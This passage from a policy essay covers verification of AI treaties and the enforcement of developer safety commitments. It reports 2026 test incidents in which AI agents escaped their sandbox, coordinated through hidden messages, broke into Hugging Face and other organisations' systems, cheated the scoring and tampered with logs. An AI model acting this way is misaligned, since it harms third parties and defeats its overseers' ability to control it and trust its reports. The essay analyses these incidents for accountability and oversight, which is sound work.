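The third is what the staff learned, such as which data helped and which settings failed. If this knowledge halves the FLOP needed for an equally good model, the year of lead time becomes six months, and the others would have to cut the unmonitored chips to 80 to restore the year. If it cuts the FLOP needed to a fifth, the laboratory could produce the model without exceeding the limit. The draft provides some protection, because runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques. It also suggests interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. One precedent it draws on is a centre founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

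Lead time will shrink even if the staff learned nothing, because chips and training methods improve everywhere. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can prevent violations of this kind indefinitely. They see it mainly as a way to oversee the most advanced models while others prepare defences. A remedy meant to provide a year of lead time therefore needs to be recalculated regularly.

### What a proof of erasure shows

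A cryptographic method called a proof of secure erasure partly solves the problem of checking deletion. An inspector fills a device's entire storage with random data and then checks that the data is all there. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that still holds all of it has no room for the weights.

This check needs only a random sample of blocks. If a state hides a one-terabyte model on a ten-terabyte drive, the drive has room for only 90% of the random data, and the chance that it can produce all 50 randomly chosen blocks is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

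The method works only if the drive is cut off from other devices and the inspector knows its true capacity. Otherwise the owner could use a hidden chip, or store the random data elsewhere and fetch it when asked. The inspector also has to cover all of a data centre's thousands of drives, backups and memory chips. Crushing the drives while inspectors watch gives the same assurance with less mathematics, but the owner loses the hardware.

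Neither method can detect a copy stored elsewhere, such as on a spare drive in a safe. Each can establish that a declaration is correct for a particular device, but not that the declaration is complete. To look for copies, inspectors need network logs, access records, interviews and whistleblowers.

A proof of erasure also does not show that the erased file was the right model, because the laboratory could offer a decoy. Inspectors can guard against this by repeating parts of the training from saved intermediate versions and checking that the results match the weights they are about to erase.

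The other states should therefore not start by demanding that the model be deleted. Iraq destroyed its weapons before anyone could examine them and then could not prove that they were gone. The model's weights are also evidence, because tests on the model may show what it was for and whether other models learned from it. The states should seal one copy on computers that both sides have secured, erase the rest, and erase the sealed copy when the investigation ends. The sealed copy could be stolen, so the investigation needs an end date. The state that broke the limit should also stop deleting its logs on the day it admits the breach. Baker and colleagues suggest that sites might store some sensitive data for only a few days to protect privacy, and a record that the weights were copied could be lost in that time.

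### Speed, secrecy and the risk of war

Such a scheme requires a ruling within days mainly because the chips may still be running. While 10,000 of them run unmonitored, the state could have a second model in less than a week. Critics can fairly say that this leaves no time to judge intent, since the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar was still unsettled after six years. But if the state switches the chips off under inspection, the other parties can take a month or two to examine the booking records and interview the engineers.

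A pause is cheap compared with the alternatives. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 idle chips cost $480,000 a day, or about $14 million for 30 days. The other parties could agree in advance to repay this if the investigation finds nothing worse than a miscount. Pausing all of a country's AI clusters would be far more expensive, and should require evidence that the problem goes beyond one laboratory. It would also leave hidden clusters running, since it applies only to declared ones.

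The Council should rule quickly on the facts and the pause, and more slowly on sanctions or confiscation. The draft allows this but does not require it. The presumption in its earlier version would allow the harshest measures before anyone investigated the state's motives.

The objection about secrets is harder to answer. A test that reports only a pass or fail reveals almost nothing else, but Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm or some of the data. An inspector who reads the training code learns much of what a competitor would pay for. The draft makes this worse for countries other than the two leaders, the United States and China, because its technical body must pass everything it receives to those two. In the earlier version, the agency kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. That rule is better for countries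 that fear industrial espionage, but the United States and China might refuse to rely on an agency that withholds evidence from them.

Better technology would help. Some chips can already run an agreed test on encrypted data and release only the result, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the current versions. Many of the other devices they describe do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Until those devices are ready, inspectors would depend more on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which need less preparation but may miss a well-kept secret. A state that has admitted a breach has a weaker claim to privacy than one merely under suspicion, except over its unrelated military and commercial work.

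Protective action is the most dangerous part of the draft. Scher and colleagues argue that states will use force against a threat to their survival whether or not a treaty mentions it, and that clear rules improve deterrence and limit abuse. Their argument is plausible for a small state with a secret project, but much less so for China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons. A government whose data centres have been attacked is unlikely to feel bound by an earlier promise not to treat the attack as a provocation.

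The draft cites the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents, but inspectors lost their access as a result of both. Attacking a data centre might lengthen the state's lead time, but it would be less useful than those attacks, because destroying 10,000 chips does not destroy a copy of the weights on a $90 drive. It could also end the access that inspectors need to find the copy.

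## When an AI developer breaks a safety commitment

Limits on AI computing power are still proposals, but AI developers have been publishing safety commitments since 2023, and some are already in dispute. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, each admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. It is still unsettled whether the break-ins breached any law or promise, and how much the companies knew beforehand.

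### What binds a developer

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its models and applying safeguards at each level of risk. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and other leading companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Each company writes its own framework, decides whether it has complied and can revise the rules. Until recently, a company that broke its own rules risked only its reputation.

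California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the upper limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework and follow it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists these larger developers' other duties, which include reporting to the state every three months on catastrophic risks from the models they use internally.

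New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
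| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| European Union, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws do not fit a break-in during a test well. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", such as theft of a model's weights, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, or a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls. If a model breaks into another company's systems and injures nobody, the incident fits only the last of these categories, and only if the model also deceived its developer. The European rules mainly concern models on the European market, so it is unclear how far they apply to a research prototype that nobody meant to release.

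SB 53 also lets each developer decide what to promise, so a company can make violations less likely by promising little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the duty as adopting a safety plan of one's choice, changing it as needed, and not violating it or lying about it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that it never planned to release. It had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do at full strength, and had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet. The models were working as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. They escaped the test environment, left messages for one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models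 and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. California alleges in its lawsuit that about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July, and its account grew from there:

| Date | What OpenAI had admitted |
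|---|---|
| 21 July | Its models carried out the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed five days earlier |
| 28 July | The models also got into four accounts on other services, and a few more in other tests |
| 26 August | An internal team noticed in late May that an agent was reaching the internet and using an improvised message board |
| By mid-November | The company had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times |

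An honest investigation would probably produce the first three steps, since OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary and promised a fuller report. The last is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave state investigators a figure of 80 cases but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks, so many of the undisclosed ones may be trivial. But California says OpenAI has refused to describe them all, so outsiders can't check whether they are.

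OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the incident "should never have occurred." It promised to isolate its tests better, monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and set clearer rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

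Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August, and on 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". California also accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it watched its tests, breaking its own internal policies, and answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted letters. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

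OpenAI and California also disagree about how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says a security alert on 19 July led its own staff to the agents, and that they connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. Dated alerts and emails between OpenAI and Hugging Face should settle this. The answer affects how much credit OpenAI deserves for admitting the breach.

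### What OpenAI knew

The dispute is about what OpenAI's staff knew and what the company authorized, both of which are easy to confuse with what the models were doing. Nobody accuses OpenAI of wanting to attack Hugging Face.

The models were trying to pass the test, which is the clearest part of the case. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, sent investigators to OpenAI after the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, and some agents refused to take part. These details help OpenAI decide how to retrain its models, but they don't excuse the company, which built the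 models, set the task and chose the safeguards.

At least one team of employees had seen by late May that something was wrong. OpenAI says the leaders who handled an outage that the agents caused on 4 July did not see the significance of this. Staff fixed the immediate fault and the hacking tests resumed. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, which are two different accusations. The company ignored the signs if the team passed on its concerns and a manager decided to carry on, and missed them if the concerns went no further than the team. Missing them would be poor supervision of the kind South Korea's science ministry showed with its laboratory. The team's messages from May and the record of who approved the restart in July would show whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them.

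The company had also chosen not to check the models' written reasoning in these hacking tests, though it was already doing so for many models in training. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had also written in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report from February, that a model skilled at hacking could succeed in sabotage or escape inside the company if it could also work alone for long periods and was inclined to attempt either. This is good evidence that OpenAI knew about this kind of risk, though not that anyone knew this particular test environment would fail. OpenAI says it had tested the environment and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. That defence is weaker for the weeks after late May, because by then a team had already seen an agent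 reach the internet.

California may not have to prove intent to win. Its courts do not require it for a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, much as a country can breach a treaty without meaning to. But a judge can consider wilfulness when setting the penalty.

The outside investigation was not designed to answer these questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days to understand how the models behaved. OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out both the warning in May and the outage.

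### Two complaints about OpenAI's frameworks

The February system card had already caused a separate dispute. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first model to receive that rating. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. It accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

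Few of the facts are in dispute. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating alone was enough to require safeguards when it used a model internally. It said it had meant to require them only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It denied any breach, but also wrote that its monitoring of internal use was not yet adequate to serve as a safeguard of this kind. So if the Midas Project reads the framework correctly, OpenAI probably broke it.

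Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes a critic who had read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. A company can easily find ambiguity in its own rule once the rule becomes inconvenient, so it matters when OpenAI adopted the narrower reading. OpenAI said it had "recently realized" the problem and explained its intended meaning in the same document that announced the High rating. An older internal document that applied the narrower reading to an earlier model would help its case considerably.

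OpenAI's own reading has another weakness. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was that capable. It also had no robust test of whether a model can work alone for long periods, but it relied on substitute tests and expert judgment to conclude that this model could not. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards even under the narrower reading.

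The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-6 Astra is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would rate each new model from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings for Astra or for two releases of GPT-5.6, according to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI replied that it had assessed these models under the older Preparedness Framework, where it gave Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". It said the newer document describes how its practices correspond to regulation. The Midas Project says the older framework has no separate rating for loss of control, the risk that the July incident had made most pressing.

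OpenAI would need to publish only twelve numbers, one for each of four categories in each of three releases. If it has assigned them, it could easily publish them and end most of the argument. If it still doesn't, it most likely never assigned them, although its lawyers may instead not want to concede that the framework required publication.

Intent matters to only some charges under SB 53. A developer that fails to follow its framework violates the Act whatever it intended. But the Act excuses a misleading statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Ambiguous wording might therefore protect OpenAI from a charge of misleading the public while leaving it liable for not following its framework.

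### Anthropic's second look at its models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It disclosed them a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

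Anthropic's confession was better timed than OpenAI's, because no victim had yet detected the breach. But it was incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth break-in from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The first search had the same weakness as an inspection of declared sites, because it covered only the runs Anthropic had thought to include.

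Anthropic also changed its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). It said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have relied on the model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed. It now identified two faults: biased reasoning that explained away signs that a target was real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

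Anthropic based this on experiments that nobody could perform on a government, in which its researchers restarted a model partway through a recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier part of the run, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explained little of what it did. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised in its reasoning that the target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It attacked far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

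The September finding is more believable because it went against Anthropic's interest, moving some of the blame from a faulty set-up to Anthropic's own product. But by then Anthropic also expected METR to read the same records, which gave it a reason to correct the account first.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Sought the test answers, and some carried on after noting that the attack might be unauthorised | Tried to finish the exercise, discounting signs that the target was real or assuming permission |
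| Staff | A team saw warning signs about six weeks before the attack | Did not notice the open connection until July, six months after the first break-in |
| Company | Left its reasoning monitors off these tests, after writing about the general risk | Relied on its partner's set-up without checking it or watching the tests live |

On present evidence, OpenAI's conduct looks worse than Anthropic's, mainly because of the warning in May. But OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. If testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring is a public nuisance, Anthropic's tests seem to qualify too.

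### What each remedy achieves

These breaches left less to dismantle than an illegal plant would. They left behind copied data and stolen credentials, and revealed models that might do the same again. The companies may also have gained time by skipping precautions.

| Remedy | What it removes | Who can check it | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model | Use of that model | People with access to the company's systems | High for a product, low for a prototype |
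| Retraining | Part of the tendency to misbehave | Anyone allowed to test the model thoroughly | Moderate |
| Deletion order | A model built through the violation | Mostly the company itself | High if the model is the business |
| Pause | The danger, while the pause lasts | People who can see the computing records | Rises every week |
| Fine | At most some of the profit | Everyone | Often low |
| Embedded assessors | Nothing directly | Readers of their reports, in part | Some loss of secrecy |

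OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the damage, which preserved it as evidence. OpenAI gave up little by doing this, because it had never meant to sell the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, is a commercial product. For such models, OpenAI points to the safeguards its customers get. In later tests, ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

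Retraining helps, but nobody can yet certify that it has worked. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic was cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

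The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further in privacy cases. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2022 it reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data collected from children, with a $1.5 million penalty. These orders are the closest thing to dismantlement in American practice because they take away what a company built by breaking the rules. But they depend on a link between the violation and the model. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI or Anthropic built its models with stolen data, so a deletion order against either company would remove a danger, not something gained through the violation. Such an order would fit better if a company trained a new model on data its agents had copied. The company normally confirms the deletion itself, and a copy could survive elsewhere, as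 with an illegal training run.

Both companies paused some of their work. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day its review turned up the first suspicious records. OpenAI paused one stage of training for the models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold, at what it called "significant cost". A training pause is more convincing than a testing pause because it delays a product. Stopping tests mainly leaves a company knowing less about how dangerous its models are, so a long halt would do harm. Outsiders would need computing records to confirm either pause, and the company decides when it ends.

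Fines are easy to verify but may be too small to matter. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control once, the total would be $400,000. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, could produce a far higher total. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender its profits from the alleged practices, but a court would have difficulty working out what a company earned by skipping precautions on a model it never sold. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also wants a judge to order the company to change its practices. That could be the most useful part of the suit, because OpenAI could not drop court-ordered monitoring the way it could drop a promise in a blog post.

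### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors do not remove anything, but most of the other remedies depend on someone being able to inspect the developer. The terms of access vary widely. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of its own incidents, and both sides can extend it. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information.

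Longer arrangements followed in the autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

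In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. As a partial safeguard, METR's report on OpenAI opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers still cannot see the redacted evidence, but they can tell whether METR thinks it matters.

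The scope of a review probably matters more than the redactions, because a developer with something to hide would be less likely to accept an open scope than a narrow one. METR has asked for more access than it had at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, run the models themselves and analyse the training data. It has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. The companies would have to consent to all this access, whereas California can issue subpoenas without their consent. But a state investigator may not know what to ask for, while METR's staff usually would.

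### Rewriting the rule

A company can also deal with a breach, or avoid one, by changing its own rule. States usually need the other parties' agreement to change a rule, which Russia failed to get under the ozone treaty. A developer can change its framework without anyone's consent, and SB 53 requires it only to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Anthropic made a major change to its safety policy in February 2026. The earlier policy said it should pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them and ensure their safety. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the new policy drops this promise. It replaces hard commitments with public goals, and Anthropic promises to grade its own progress towards them.

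Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if responsible developers paused while less careful ones went ahead. It had hoped its original policy would lead competitors to adopt similar ones and strengthen them over time, and suggested this had not worked. It also said the policy was out of step with Washington's opposition to regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

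The change came in the same week that the Pentagon threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic loosened its limits on military use. The two may be unrelated, because the dispute was about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not about pausing training, and Anthropic was refusing to give way on either point.

Critics had raised the main objection in May 2025, over a smaller change. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, Obsolete reported that the company had dropped the promise, and that the change was discussed only in a marked-up PDF. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that the current one did set thresholds for the fourth level, and that its board must approve any revision. Obsolete answered that the new thresholds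 were less detailed than the promised ones, and asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. It wanted companies to distinguish clarifying a detail from abandoning a promise.

Anthropic was more open in February 2026, since it announced the change and acknowledged that the new goals were not hard commitments. The objection still applies, though, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that is when Anthropic gave it up. Anthropic is right that one company's pause does not stop the others, but it had competitors in 2023 too. It could have kept a promise to pause on the condition that its rivals also paused and let outsiders verify it. By September it was supporting something close to this, a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing AI development.

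Since its breach, OpenAI has asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could compromise another organisation's confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would be useful because it would help close the gap in the Act that the Hugging Face incident exposed. But the request is weak evidence of contrition, because OpenAI had already promised to do such monitoring and the amendment would impose the same burden on its competitors.

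Regulators could judge each model by the framework in force when the company decided to test or release it, and apply later changes only to later models, so that companies cannot escape responsibility for a breach by rewriting the framework. Anthropic's February change would be valid under this rule, since nobody has shown that Anthropic was already obliged to pause. OpenAI's clarification that month would not settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI issued it together with the model it was meant to excuse.
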